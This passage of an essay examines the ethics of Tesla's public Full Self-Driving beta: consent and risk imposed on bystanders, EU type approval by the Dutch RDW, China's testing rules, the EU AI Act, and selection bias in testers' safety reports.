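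It is harder to say whether FSD is still experimental in 2026. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, considers a technology experimental as long as people have too little experience of it to judge its benefits and risks. Ten billion miles is a great deal of experience, but a version that works very differently from the last one brings back some of the uncertainty, though surely not all. Dropping the word "Beta" from the name makes no difference.

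The second premise should be that the beta adds to the risk the same owner would impose by driving unaided, since every moving car puts people at risk. If an attentive owner with FSD is safer than the owner alone, the cyclist beside the car is better off and has much less to complain about. She could still object that the company did not know this when it released the software.

The third premise is nearly true. A pedestrian can recognise a Tesla but can't tell whether FSD is on, and can refuse to take part only by staying away from roads. The San Francisco residents could at least write to a commission.

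The fourth premise causes the most trouble. Without its final clause, it would forbid nearly all research. Steel notes that almost any clinical trial affects outsiders, if only by making parking harder near the clinic, and that if everyone affected had to consent, a single refusal would stop the study.

Critics also can't rescue this argument by saying that all imposed risk requires consent. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that you could then veto my driving in your town and I could veto the coal fire in your house, until we had "a society of stalemates". Steel adds a case in which the vetoes conflict. If I drive to work, I very slightly endanger pedestrians. If I stay in my flat, I very slightly raise the chance that the floor collapses onto my downstairs neighbour. I have to do one or the other, so the pedestrians and the neighbour can't both have a right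 to forbid the risk I impose on them.

So the critics' case depends on the final clause of the fourth premise. If individual consent is impossible, they need to say what must take its place.

### Risks that people impose on each other

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and asks when something else outweighs it. Risk analysts usually accept a risk if the total benefit is greater than the total harm. Hansson objects that this lets a large gain for some people justify almost anything done to others. He then builds a better rule in steps.

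Hansson proposes that people may be exposed to risk only if each of them gains from society's whole system of risk-taking and gets a fair share of the gains. A rule that nobody should face a risk unless she herself gains more from it would end all car traffic, since a stranger's drive across town does nothing for her. Hansson's rule permits driving because it allows exchanges. You may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way, and we both get to travel. People also exchange different kinds of risk, as when I live near a factory that makes something you use and you live near one that makes something I use. The shares must be fair because otherwise one class could be made to do all the dangerous work, as long as it was slightly better off than it would be outside society.

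Under standard risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the expected gains exceed the expected harms when added up over the whole population. Hansson wants the expected gains to exceed the expected harms for each person, counting everything that person gains and risks under the whole system, and then asks whether the gains are fairly divided.

A public beta might pass the first part of this test. If it adds a very small risk for a few years and brings much safer cars sooner, most pedestrians will benefit overall. The exceptions are people who bear the risk now but won't live long enough to see enough of the benefit. In RAND's early-release scenario, the lives saved are spread over the decades to 2070, so an 80-year-old pedestrian today will miss most of that benefit. Supporters can answer that she has already benefited from medicines and machines that earlier generations tested at some risk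 to themselves, and that those benefits count under Hansson's rule.

Fairness is harder to show. The maker keeps the data, charges for the software and decides when the risk is low enough, while the pedestrian depends on the maker's judgement. Hansson notes that the two sides in the nuclear power debate often failed to address each other's arguments, because supporters talked about how small the risk was and opponents about whether anyone had the right to impose it. Much the same has happened in the debate over FSD.

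Steel thinks a community can give permission where individuals can't, and in a democracy it has usually done so already. Voters elect the governments that write the rules, so researchers who follow the law have the community's permission. Steel makes an exception where a state badly fails to represent some group, but wants it to be narrow, because a broad exception would also leave every real government without the authority to set speed limits or taxes.

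This argument is a serious answer to Tesla's critics. American law allowed companies to sell Level 2 features without approval, and voters could have elected people who would change the law. But this permission is fairly weak. Steel writes about biomedical research, where review boards and detailed rules already exist. California left Tesla's pilot out of its testing reports, but it did not decide that residents should accept the test. Legal permission also would not have covered rolling stops, since drivers must stop fully at a stop sign.

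The robotaxi comments also test Steel's view. In that case a public body did consider the matter and approve it, but some residents still said that nobody had asked their permission. Steel can fairly reply that an outvoted resident has no personal veto, just as people who oppose a new road have none.

Van de Poel also rejects individual consent. It would give everyone a veto, and with a new technology the information that people would need in order to agree may not exist yet. He replaces it with sixteen conditions, which he derives from the principles of medical ethics. He means them as a framework for argument, and a strong enough reason can override any of them. Nine of them are especially relevant to Tesla's beta in the United States:

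| Condition | Tesla's beta |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways of learning first | Tesla used simulation and employee testing, but customers found the false-braking fault of October 2021 |
| Be able and willing to stop | Tesla withdrew that version within hours |
| Scale up deliberately | Tesla did so at first, then dropped its entry test in November 2022 |
| Inform the people affected | Owners saw warnings; bystanders saw nothing |
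| Obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body | American law required none before release |
| Give those people influence over the test | Owners could report faults; bystanders had no direct channel |
| Let them withdraw | Owners could switch FSD off; bystanders could only avoid the road |
| Divide hazards and benefits fairly | Disputed |
| Make harm reversible, or compensate for it | Tesla set up no scheme for bystanders, which left insurance and the courts |

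Tesla does best on the conditions about controlling the test and worst on those about people outside the car. It could have met several of the latter without asking each pedestrian for consent, so the impossibility of getting individual consent doesn't excuse its failure to meet them.

### The learner driver, point by point

How well the supporters' comparison with learner drivers holds up depends on which part of a learner's training we look at.

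The first comparison is with driver licensing. The Vice writer describes a video of about half an hour's driving in San Jose with version 8.2 of the beta. The car waited behind a parked vehicle, tried to drive down railway tracks and cut off another car, and the owner had to stop it from running over a kerb and some pylons. Any examiner would have failed it, though a teenager who fails can practise again the next day beside a licensed adult, and the Tesla had a licensed adult in it too. A clearer difference is that a public examiner decides when a learner may drive alone, whereas Tesla decided for itself when its software was ready for more customers.

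As a supervisor, the owner has one advantage over a parent, which is being able to reach the brake pedal and steering wheel, while a parent in the passenger seat usually has to shout. But a parent gets to know one learner's weaknesses over several months, and an update can change a car's driving overnight.

Britain requires a red L on a learner's car so that other drivers can leave more room, which makes learner driving easier to defend on this point than FSD testing. The contrast is weaker in the United States, where most FSD driving takes place, because most states require no such sign. Insurance hardly separates the two cases, since FSD owners and learners generally both need cover for injuries to other people.

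A bigger difference is who gains. Almost every driver was once a learner, so drivers put up with learners because other people once put up with them. This is very close to the exchange that Hansson describes. But most pedestrians will never release a beta, and Tesla gets a product to sell from the training.

A software fault can also affect many cars at once, while learners make their mistakes independently. If 10,000 learners each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on a given day, one crashes on average, and more than five almost never do. If 10,000 cars run the same software, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that a shared fault makes all of them crash, the average is still one crash a day, but all 10,000 crashes happen on the same day. Real software faults are much less uniform than this, and withdrawing the software quickly limits the damage. Still, a town that can cope with learners'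 crashes spread over years might not cope with the same number in one morning.

People tolerate learner drivers, which shows that they can accept some risk from training without individual consent. They accept it under public rules, with an outside examiner and a benefit that nearly everyone shares. The early FSD beta only partly met these conditions.

### Substitutes for consent

Emergency medicine researchers have already faced a version of this problem. A patient who arrives unconscious can't agree to join a trial, yet doctors need trials to improve emergency care. An American rule, 21 CFR 50.24, allows some of these trials without the patient's consent. A review board must approve each trial, and the researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will run, tell the public about it beforehand and publish the results afterwards.

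Goedicke and colleagues suggest that approval by public authorities could serve much of the same purpose for road tests, provided they have enough data to know what they are approving. Bystanders would then at least have an informed official considering their interests. They would also find out that a test was happening and whether it had gone badly.

The comparison leaves out that the emergency rule applies only when the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial might help the patient. A pedestrian has no life-threatening condition that Tesla's test might treat. Consultation may also change very little. Steel points out that the Food and Drug Administration asks researchers to consider what a community tells them but does not require them to follow it. In the early 2000s, the team behind an HIV-prevention trial in Cambodia held many public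 meetings, where people demanded insurance that would continue after the trial. The American funder could not commit money for that, participants in the meetings felt stonewalled, and the Cambodian authorities cancelled the trial after a public controversy.

Goedicke and colleagues develop data sharing further than any other substitute. They would require companies to report how their test cars operate, with more detail on crashes, near-crashes and disengagements, and would have a trusted body share the data. They compare this with the public database of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. If one company's car misreads a certain kind of junction, its rivals can fix the same weakness before their own cars hurt someone. The people who bear the risk would then get some of the safety benefit earlier.

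But sharing data gives bystanders no say in whether the test takes place, and it does nothing for someone the car has already injured. It could also create a privacy problem, because cameras on test cars record passers-by. In a keyword count, Nordhoff found 42 sentences about data privacy and fewer about public engagement.

A visible mark on the car, like a learner's plate, would be much cheaper. If a light came on whenever FSD was in use, cyclists would know to leave more room, and pedestrians would know that the software was driving. Many San Francisco commenters disliked driverless cars because they could not make eye contact with a driver before crossing. A Tesla on FSD does have a person in the driver's seat, but without the light, a pedestrian may take a glance from that person as a sign that the car will stop.

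Marking a test car warns people but doesn't let them choose whether to take part in the test. San Franciscans could already recognise the robotaxis, and some still objected to them. A few stepped in front of the cars to test them, or put traffic cones on them to make them stop. A company might reasonably worry that people would do the same to a marked Tesla while a customer was inside.

Compensation can mean payment for injuries or a share of the profits for everyone who carried the risk. Payment for injuries is less controversial, and van de Poel asks for it when harm can't be reversed. A company could pay into a fund that compensated injured bystanders without making them prove in court whose fault the crash was. The fund could do little for someone who was killed, and it would pay nothing to the many people whom the test endangered but did not hurt. The San Francisco resident who complained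 of "zero compensation" meant a share of the profits. Nobody could work out what each passer-by was owed, but a payment to the city for safer crossings would come close to sharing the profits with them.

Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, proposed that the agencies that fund medical research keep a national list of ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives. If a study posed a substantial risk to bystanders who could not protect themselves, a small group from the list would judge beforehand whether it was worth running and what precautions it needed, and would publish its opinion. Bystanders would get an independent judgement and a public record of the reasons, but still no vote. The proposal depends on a funder that can withhold the money. Tesla pays for its own tests, so only a public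 authority with the power to delay a release could make it wait for the group's opinion.

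## The case for official approval before release, in Europe and China

In the European Union, a carmaker cannot offer customers a system like FSD until a public authority has examined and approved it. In 2025 China's government told carmakers to get approval before they tested driver-assistance updates on customers. People who hold the third view of public betas want every country to require an official examination before customers use such systems.

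A company can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so somebody has to decide for them. A vehicle authority is supposed to work for pedestrians as much as for Tesla and its customers. It can demand test results that no pedestrian could obtain, and refuse permission if the results are poor. If it decides badly, voters can replace the government that oversees it.

Supporters of early release should find some of this attractive. Singer's condition for agreeing with Musk was that Musk be "right about the facts", and an approval authority's job is to check them. Critics get a judge of the risk who doesn't sell the software. But approval is worth much less if the authority sees only what the maker shows it, or if outsiders can't learn why it approved the software. Approval also takes time, and if the software does save lives, some people it would have saved will die while officials test it.

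### Type approval and the exemption for new technology

Type approval is official permission a maker needs before selling a vehicle or feature. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, contrasts it with the American system, in which makers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components. A maker can choose which EU country's authority to apply to, and an ordinary approval from one country is valid throughout the EU.

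For an ordinary approval, the authority checks the product against written requirements. For FSD, these are in UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 driver assistance. FSD did not meet them. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that the current rules allow hands-free systems only on highways, and Tesla wanted customers to use FSD in towns as well.

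Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation provides a way round this for new technology:

1. The maker applies to one national authority. It must show that the technology offers at least the same level of safety and environmental protection as the existing requirements, as the Finnish transport agency Traficom explains.
2. If the evidence persuades the authority, it grants a provisional approval that is valid only in its own country.
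3. Other countries may recognise that approval on their own roads while they wait for an EU decision.
4. The European Commission drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles. It needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing 65% of the EU's population.
5. If the draft passes, the approval becomes valid throughout the EU. If it fails, the national approvals lapse after six months, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

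Ford had already used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Tesla's application was harder to judge because it covered city streets, where there are far more pedestrians and cyclists. Rules written for motorway systems give an authority little help in deciding what "the same level of safety" means at a busy junction.

### What the Dutch authority examined

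Tesla approached RDW in late 2024, and the two began a joint testing programme that lasted about 18 months. In November 2025, Tesla posted a call to action on X about its application. RDW replied that Tesla was due to show in February 2026 that the system met the required standards, but that the schedule was not yet certain. RDW granted approval on 10 April, so the public pressure did not get Tesla a decision by February.

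RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the agency's staff spent more than 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads, in conditions including heavy city traffic and extreme weather, and completed more than 1,000 test runs. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that test vehicles had driven in Europe with FSD, and compared these vehicles with recent Teslas without FSD.

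That is a much fairer comparison than one with all American traffic. But at the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have only about two reported crashes in 1.8 million kilometres (about 1.1 million miles). That is too few to tell a good system from a mediocre one, so RDW must have relied mainly on its test runs and on smaller errors. It has not published which errors it counted or how many it found.

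RDW says it checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. These checks partly address the worry about relying on the maker. An audit can find missing or altered records but is less likely to reveal that nobody tested a particular situation. RDW's own test runs reduce that risk because RDW could test situations Tesla had not thought of.

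Under the approval, owners may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them free to take over at once. Sensors check the driver's eyes and hands, and the car warns an inattentive driver and eventually locks the system temporarily. RDW also made Tesla report on the system monthly instead of yearly, so the authority keeps learning from customers after approval. In that respect, a provisional approval still resembles a public beta.

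By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. That is 15 million miles, about a twentieth of the 275 million needed to support a claim about deaths, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Human drivers would have about 28 reported crashes over that distance at the American rate, so it is enough for a first look at ordinary crashes. If FSD had none, that would be impressive. However, RDW doesn't say what makes an incident "relevant", and it might not count a crash that it blamed on another driver.

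RDW also warns that the European and American versions of FSD have different software and functions and are not comparable. This weakens any argument that American crashes prove the European version dangerous, but also weakens Tesla's case at least as much, because the billions of miles American customers have driven are then weak evidence about the software on Dutch roads.

The Dutch figures also allow a rough estimate of how many lives FSD could have saved without the 18-month testing delay. At the pace of those first two months, owners would have driven about 200 million kilometres in that time. Human drivers would cause roughly 1.3 deaths over that distance at the American rate, so even a system ten times safer would have saved about one life. The EU has about 25 times as many people as the Netherlands, so if all of them used FSD at the Dutch rate, the same delay would lead to about 30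 more deaths, on the very favourable assumption that FSD is ten times safer. Those deaths matter, but a serious fault in a fleet of that size could cause far more.

### What Tesla sent to the regulators

Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes correspondence that journalists obtained through public records requests. In November 2024, Tesla wrote to RDW that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads", and included a link to its own safety report. Soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager emailed the Swedish regulators a slide presentation claiming that Teslas using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives and prevented 1.9 million injuries.

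Researchers told Reuters that these figures were highly misleading, partly because Tesla counted only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, while the American average included milder ones. The figure of 32,000 lives also depended on replacing every vehicle in the United States, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla on FSD.

RDW replied that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, agreed that one could doubt Tesla's claim but said it had played no part in the assessment, according to ANP's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026). The Swedish regulators said they would look beyond headline figures. Reuters' evidence of what Tesla sent doesn't show that either authority believed it.

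The Norwegian road authority provides some independent support for RDW. It reviewed the Dutch data and found that they differed from the statistics on Tesla's website, which made the cars look safer. So the people deciding on the approval had more realistic figures than the public did. An expert authority is supposed to help in this way, but Tesla's customers and everyone around them were still forming their opinions from the worse figures.

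Greece is a more worrying case. A regulator there said data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showed a very significant drop in accidents, but the transport ministry would not tell Reuters whether the data came from Tesla's safety report.

Outsiders cannot easily check the better figures. RDW refuses to publish its test results or explain how it evaluated them, saying this would reveal trade secrets. Reuters found that Tesla had pressed for secrecy from the start. In April 2025, a Tesla representative asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and said Tesla could not provide more information until they had settled the matter. RDW says it makes its own decisions about secrecy. Regulators in six other European countries also told Reuters that they could not release test data.

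Some secrecy is reasonable, since rivals could learn from a detailed account of how Tesla's software works, but it is harder to see why RDW must hide how many times the car failed to yield to a cyclist in its tests. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why the testing and results "couldn't be public". RDW has also changed its main conclusion without showing the evidence for either version. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but by June it called the system "at least as safe".

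A spokesperson for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group based in Brussels, suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for an independent researcher to verify. That would keep most trade secrets from competitors. It would also give people outside the authorities a reason to believe the result without having to trust RDW.

### Who speaks for the bystanders

ETSC has come closest to representing bystanders in the European process. It objected to both the evidence and the procedure in an open letter of 30 April, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). ETSC knew of no convincing research showing that assisted driving prevents more crashes than the automatic braking and lane-keeping systems that EU law already requires. It also pointed to two open federal investigations in the United States, one into whether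 FSD warns drivers when its cameras can't see properly and another into traffic violations such as running red lights.

ETSC sent RDW nine questions. Several covered things a pedestrian would want to know, such as whether RDW had tested the system at night and what the car does if the driver is holding a phone. ETSC also asked how RDW had assessed drivers' tendency to trust the system too much after weeks or months of use. This tendency is especially hard to test for before release, because RDW's testers stayed alert as part of their job.

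The procedural complaint was that the committee meets behind closed doors and gives outside groups no formal way to ask questions or state their views. The vote also matters beyond Tesla because, if the EU grants the exemption, Article 40 of the same regulation requires the Commission to take steps to adapt the ordinary rules, so other makers might later offer similar systems. ETSC wanted public discussions first, and called the committee "unelected" in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*.

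That criticism is a little unfair, since the members represent national governments that voters can remove. But voters can't hold a minister to account for a decision if they don't know what evidence the ministry saw. Reuters reports that Tesla owners inundated regulators with messages that quoted the company's statistics and urged quick approval. The correspondence contains no comparable campaign by cyclists, perhaps because few of them knew about the pending decision.

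Other countries recognised the Dutch approval before the vote. Lithuania was the first, and Estonia followed in May. ETSC asked the rest to wait for safety evidence from Dutch roads, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026). This is sensible advice for Belgium or Sweden, but it makes Dutch pedestrians the test population for everyone else. By the beginning of December, twelve countries, including Italy, had recognised the approval.

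### The speed setting and the EU vote

The other governments did get the system changed. The version that RDW approved in April let the driver set a "speed offset" of up to 50% above the limit, so the car could drive at 75 kilometres an hour on a street with a limit of 50. A car at 75 hits with 2.25 times the energy of one at 50, because the energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed.

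In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the European Commission and member states to reject the speed offset function and a related one. Sweden, France and Croatia had raised similar concerns. Germany promised to vote for approval if Tesla renamed the system and limited the offset to 10%, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Lambert reported that Tesla changed the name in October, after Germany had called it misleading.

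On 3 November RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla, including a cut in the speed offset from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The new maximum on the same street is 55 kilometres an hour, and a collision at that speed has about 1.2 times the energy of one at the limit. The offset also returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car. Jakobi adds that the driver must now hold the wheel when travelling above 130 kilometres an hour and that the car warns about inattention earlier.

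Other countries could thus use the need for their votes to fix something that the first authority had let through. The fix took nearly seven months, during which Dutch owners could use the higher setting. A pedestrian in Amsterdam might reasonably wonder why RDW approved that setting, which its public explanation of the approval doesn't mention.

The EU vote has been delayed repeatedly. The committee took no vote at two earlier meetings, and the Commission moved the next one from 1 to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi reported on 2 December that the Commission was preparing a draft decision, and that everyone involved still thought technical changes were needed before approval.

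France refused in July to approve the system as it was, citing speeding and weak monitoring of the driver. Loupia (2026) reported in *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE* that the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced on 4 December that France would vote yes. France and Germany together have about a third of the EU's population, so the 65% threshold is much easier to reach with both. Tesla's changes address each of the French objections at least in part, but no public test results show whether the new attention warnings work. If the vote succeeds, Tesla will decide when to switch the system on in France and in which cars.

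### China's restrictions on testing with customers

China acted more directly against testing on customers, following a fatal crash. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7, an electric saloon, approached roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on. The system warned the driver, who took over, and seconds later the car struck a concrete barrier at about 97 kilometres an hour. The three people who died were all in the car, so the crash that led to China's restrictions was mainly a failure to protect users.

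On 16 April, China's industry ministry called in nearly 60 representatives of the car industry. Reuters, citing a transcript of the meeting, reported that the ministry told carmakers to stop using remote software updates to test and improve driver assistance in customers' cars without approval. They would have to verify a new version themselves, then get official permission to send it out. The ministry also told them not to advertise such systems as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving".

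The ministry's own public summary was milder. In it, the ministry told carmakers to test thoroughly, explain their systems' limits and avoid exaggeration. The clearest restriction on customer testing was therefore an instruction given at a meeting, which a company can't read or challenge as it could a published law. Chinese carmakers had good reason to comply anyway, because they need the ministry's permission to sell new models.

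Before the April meeting, a notice in February 2025 had tightened official control of software updates. In September the ministry published a draft of a compulsory national standard for Level 2 systems, planned to apply from 2027. It would require driver monitoring and specified tests on tracks and roads. A published standard would give makers and the public the same list of requirements, which the April meeting did not.

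China has had separate rules for road tests of Level 3 and higher systems since 2021. A company needs permission from local authorities, a trained safety driver and at least five million yuan of insurance for each car. Each car must also carry a clearly visible notice that it is a test vehicle, so that people nearby can be careful. When the ministry allowed two Level 3 models onto public roads in December 2025, it limited the trial to designated operating companies on specified roads and did not open it to ordinary buyers.

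These test rules give bystanders a warning and a source of compensation, both of which Tesla's American beta lacked, but no say in the testing. The same ministry promotes the Chinese car industry, so it has its own reasons to want the technology to succeed.

### Informed consent in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, has rules that seem at first to fit public betas well. Article 60 lets a company test certain "high-risk" AI systems in the real world before putting them on the market, including systems for choosing job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The company must submit a test plan to the national market surveillance authority for approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved where national law allows that. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six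 more.

Article 61 requires the company to get informed consent from the test subjects. The company must tell them the purpose and length of the test, that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason, and how to ask for the system's decision about them to be reversed or disregarded. It must also record the consent and give each person a copy. The main exception is for law enforcement, where asking for consent might make the test impossible. Tests run under this exception must not harm the subjects.

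Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act do not apply to Tesla's vehicles, because the Act leaves vehicles to the type-approval rules and only a few of its other provisions cover them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act, including a separate route for real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles, under written agreements with willing member states.

Even if the articles covered cars, they would probably not help a cyclist in the next lane. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test, and riding past a test car is hardly participation in the ordinary sense. Lawmakers are also unlikely to have meant the word to include everyone the car might hit, because the company would then need a signed form from each of them and could not test on public roads.

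The same gap can appear in tests that don't involve cars. Suppose an employer tests software that ranks job applicants, and half of them agree to take part. An applicant who refused might still miss an interview because the software scored someone else too high. Article 60 helps by requiring that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions, but the applicant who refused has to find out about the mistake first. The company must register its test in an EU database, but the public can see the entry only if the company agrees.

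### The three sets of rules compared

| | Tesla's system in the EU | China | High-risk AI under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | A national vehicle authority, then the member states for EU-wide use | The industry ministry for updates to customers' cars; local authorities for road tests | The national market surveillance authority |
| Who may test | Tesla and RDW before approval; owners may use the system afterwards | Companies with permission and trained safety drivers | The company, with subjects who consent |
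| What bystanders are told | That RDW has approved the system, but not its test results | A notice on Level 3 to 5 test cars | Nothing, unless they count as subjects |
| What the company must report | Monthly safety data to RDW | Software updates, and serious crashes in road tests | Serious incidents and the final results |

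## What enthusiasts' reports can and cannot show

European officials could demand test results from Tesla before letting customers use FSD. In the United States, most of what the public knew about the beta came from Tesla or from volunteers who used it. The volunteers found real faults, and their videos were often more informative than Tesla's statistics. But they weren't typical drivers, and they didn't report everything that happened. This can cause selection bias, an error that arises when the people, trips or events in the evidence differ systematically from the ones we want to know about.

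It can enter at five points:

- Who joins: some owners want the beta and get into it, and others don't.
- Where and when they use it: a tester can switch FSD on in a quiet suburb and off near a school.
- When they take over: once the driver brakes, nobody can see what the car would have done.
- What they report: testers may keep quiet about a fault, or not notice it.
- Who stays: owners who dislike the software stop using it, so later figures leave them out.

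### How careful drivers can make software look safe

Suppose careful owners crash 0.5 times per million miles and other owners crash 2 times. The software has no effect on either group. Careful owners drive half the miles in the comparison fleet but 90% of the miles in the beta. The crash rates per million miles are:

Comparison fleet: (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.25

Beta: (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 2) = 0.65

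The beta seems to cut crashes by 48%, although the software had no effect on them. Even harmful software could seem to reduce crashes. If it made every owner crash 50% more often, the beta's crash rate would be 0.975, still 22% below the comparison fleet's. It would have to nearly double every owner's crash rate before the raw figures showed any harm.

If the maker knows which owners are careful, it can correct this. It works out the beta's crash rate for each group separately, then gives the two groups equal weight, as in the comparison fleet:

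(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.25

The correction removes the false benefit but makes the figure less precise, because half of it now depends on the few miles that less careful owners drove. In 10 million beta miles, those owners would drive one million and crash about twice, so one crash more or fewer would change the result a lot.

The correction also works only for traits that somebody has measured. Suppose all owners crash three times as often on roads they don't know. Careful owners crash 0.25 times per million miles on familiar roads and 0.75 times on unfamiliar ones, while the others crash 1 and 3 times. The comparison fleet drives half its miles on each kind of road, which gives the same averages as before. Beta testers drive 80% of their miles on familiar roads, but nobody records this. Careful testers then crash 0.35 times per million miles and other testers 1.4 times. Weighting the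 two groups equally gives the beta a rate of 0.875, which is 30% below the comparison rate of 1.25, even though the software still has no effect. An analyst who had corrected for careful driving might well credit the software with the difference.

The bias can also make software look worse than it is, for example if testers seek out the hardest junctions. So it isn't safe to subtract a fixed percentage from every figure that comes from enthusiasts.

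### Who joins

In the beta's first year, owners had no formal way to apply. Tesla picked the testers, and according to Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*, they all seemed to be investors, fan club presidents or other publicly loyal customers. Most of those with video channels also posted referral links, which earned them benefits such as free charging. Teslarati (2021) reported that in March 2021 Musk invited owners who wanted the software to "let us know". That widened the group, but mostly to people keen enough to follow his posts. Fortune (2021) found that many fans were happy to help without pay if they could try the software before their neighbors did.

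In September 2021, the Safety Score replaced this with a formula that combined five measurements: forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and how often Autopilot shut off because the driver wasn't paying attention. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people use automated machines, told Vice that these were sensible signs of good and bad driving, but warned that anyone can pretend to be a good driver for a short time.

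Within 48 hours, owners were describing on Twitter how they raised their scores by not braking for cyclists or by driving round and round the block. Vice's *Tesla Drivers Say They Can Easily Cheat Tesla’s Safety Score* collected further methods from owners' videos and posts:

- An owner who had just braked hard could hold down two controls on the steering wheel to restart the car's computer, which seemed to erase that drive from the score.
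- The formula measured hard braking as a share of all braking time. An owner with 2 seconds of hard braking in 100 seconds could halve the figure by braking gently for another 100 seconds.
- An owner could leave the programme, rejoin, and get a perfect score after one careful mile.

Some of these tricks made the roads more dangerous while owners were trying to prove they were safe drivers. Tesla eventually addressed one obvious problem with a formula, included in its *Previous Safety Score Versions*, that does not count braking for a yellow light if the car has detected the light.

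Nobody knows how many people cheated. The score may have improved some owners' driving, and a CleanTechnica article (2021) called early access "the perfect carrot" for safer habits. But even a little cheating makes the correction in the worked example inaccurate, because an analyst who sorts owners by score will put some careless drivers in the careful group.

Tesla provided some evidence that the applicants differed from other owners. In October 2021 it said that customers using the score were 30% less likely to crash, according to InsideEVs. About 150,000 cars were using it, most of them still without the beta. Careful owners may have been more likely to sign up, or signing up may have made owners more careful. Either way, if the 30% figure is right, a beta limited to these owners would look 30% safer than other Teslas even if the software had no effect.

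One of the beta's most impressive early safety records would be remarkable for average drivers but fairly ordinary for careful ones. Teslarati (2021) reported that the first 2,000 or so testers had recorded no accidents in nearly 12 months. If they drove two million miles in total, average American drivers would have about four reported crashes over the same distance, at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, and about a 2% chance of having none. The careful owners in the worked example would average one crash without FSD and have a 37% chance of having none.

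NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, had trouble getting access to the FSD beta. It owned a Tesla with the FSD option and had driven it more than 700 miles in early 2022, with a safety score of 99. On 27 January it emailed Tesla to ask why the car still lacked the beta, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces* (2022). The email appeared on Twitter in August, and Musk replied, "ok we'll turn it on." Tesla had begun admitting owners with scores of 99 the previous autumn, so the score doesn't explain the delay. For months the agency could not test the software in its own car, though nothing shows that Tesla kept the car out deliberately.

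Tesla again chose sympathetic users when it launched its robotaxi service in June 2025. Bloomberg News' *Tesla’s Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* described the first riders as a "friendly group" of small investors and social media influencers. Fortune (2025) described their very positive first impressions as unsurprising.

### Where people use it, and when they take over

The most detailed accounts of how owners used the beta come from 103 interviews reported in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited Tesla owners through online forums and social media and spoke to each for about 80 minutes between February and June 2022. Of these owners, 82% had the beta and the rest had only Autopilot. Of the whole group, 91% were men and 30% were engineers.

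Nordhoff and colleagues point out that the drivers they interviewed had selected themselves by buying the car, seeking the beta and agreeing to an interview, and were therefore likely to be more enthusiastic and outspoken than the general population. They still complained a great deal. Many said FSD made driving more stressful because they had to be ready for a mistake at any moment. Enthusiasm can't easily explain such complaints, so they are probably more reliable than the praise.

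Interviews like these can show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often. Nordhoff and colleagues reported a behaviour only if at least five people mentioned it, which guards against one person's odd habit. The interviews could also have missed a lot. Even in a random sample of 103, a behaviour that nobody mentioned might still occur among nearly 3% of owners, which would be about 10,000 of the 362,758 cars that Tesla counted in February 2023.

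*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) used the same interviews to study takeovers, and *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) reused 99 of them, so findings shared by all three papers count as evidence from one sample of enthusiasts.

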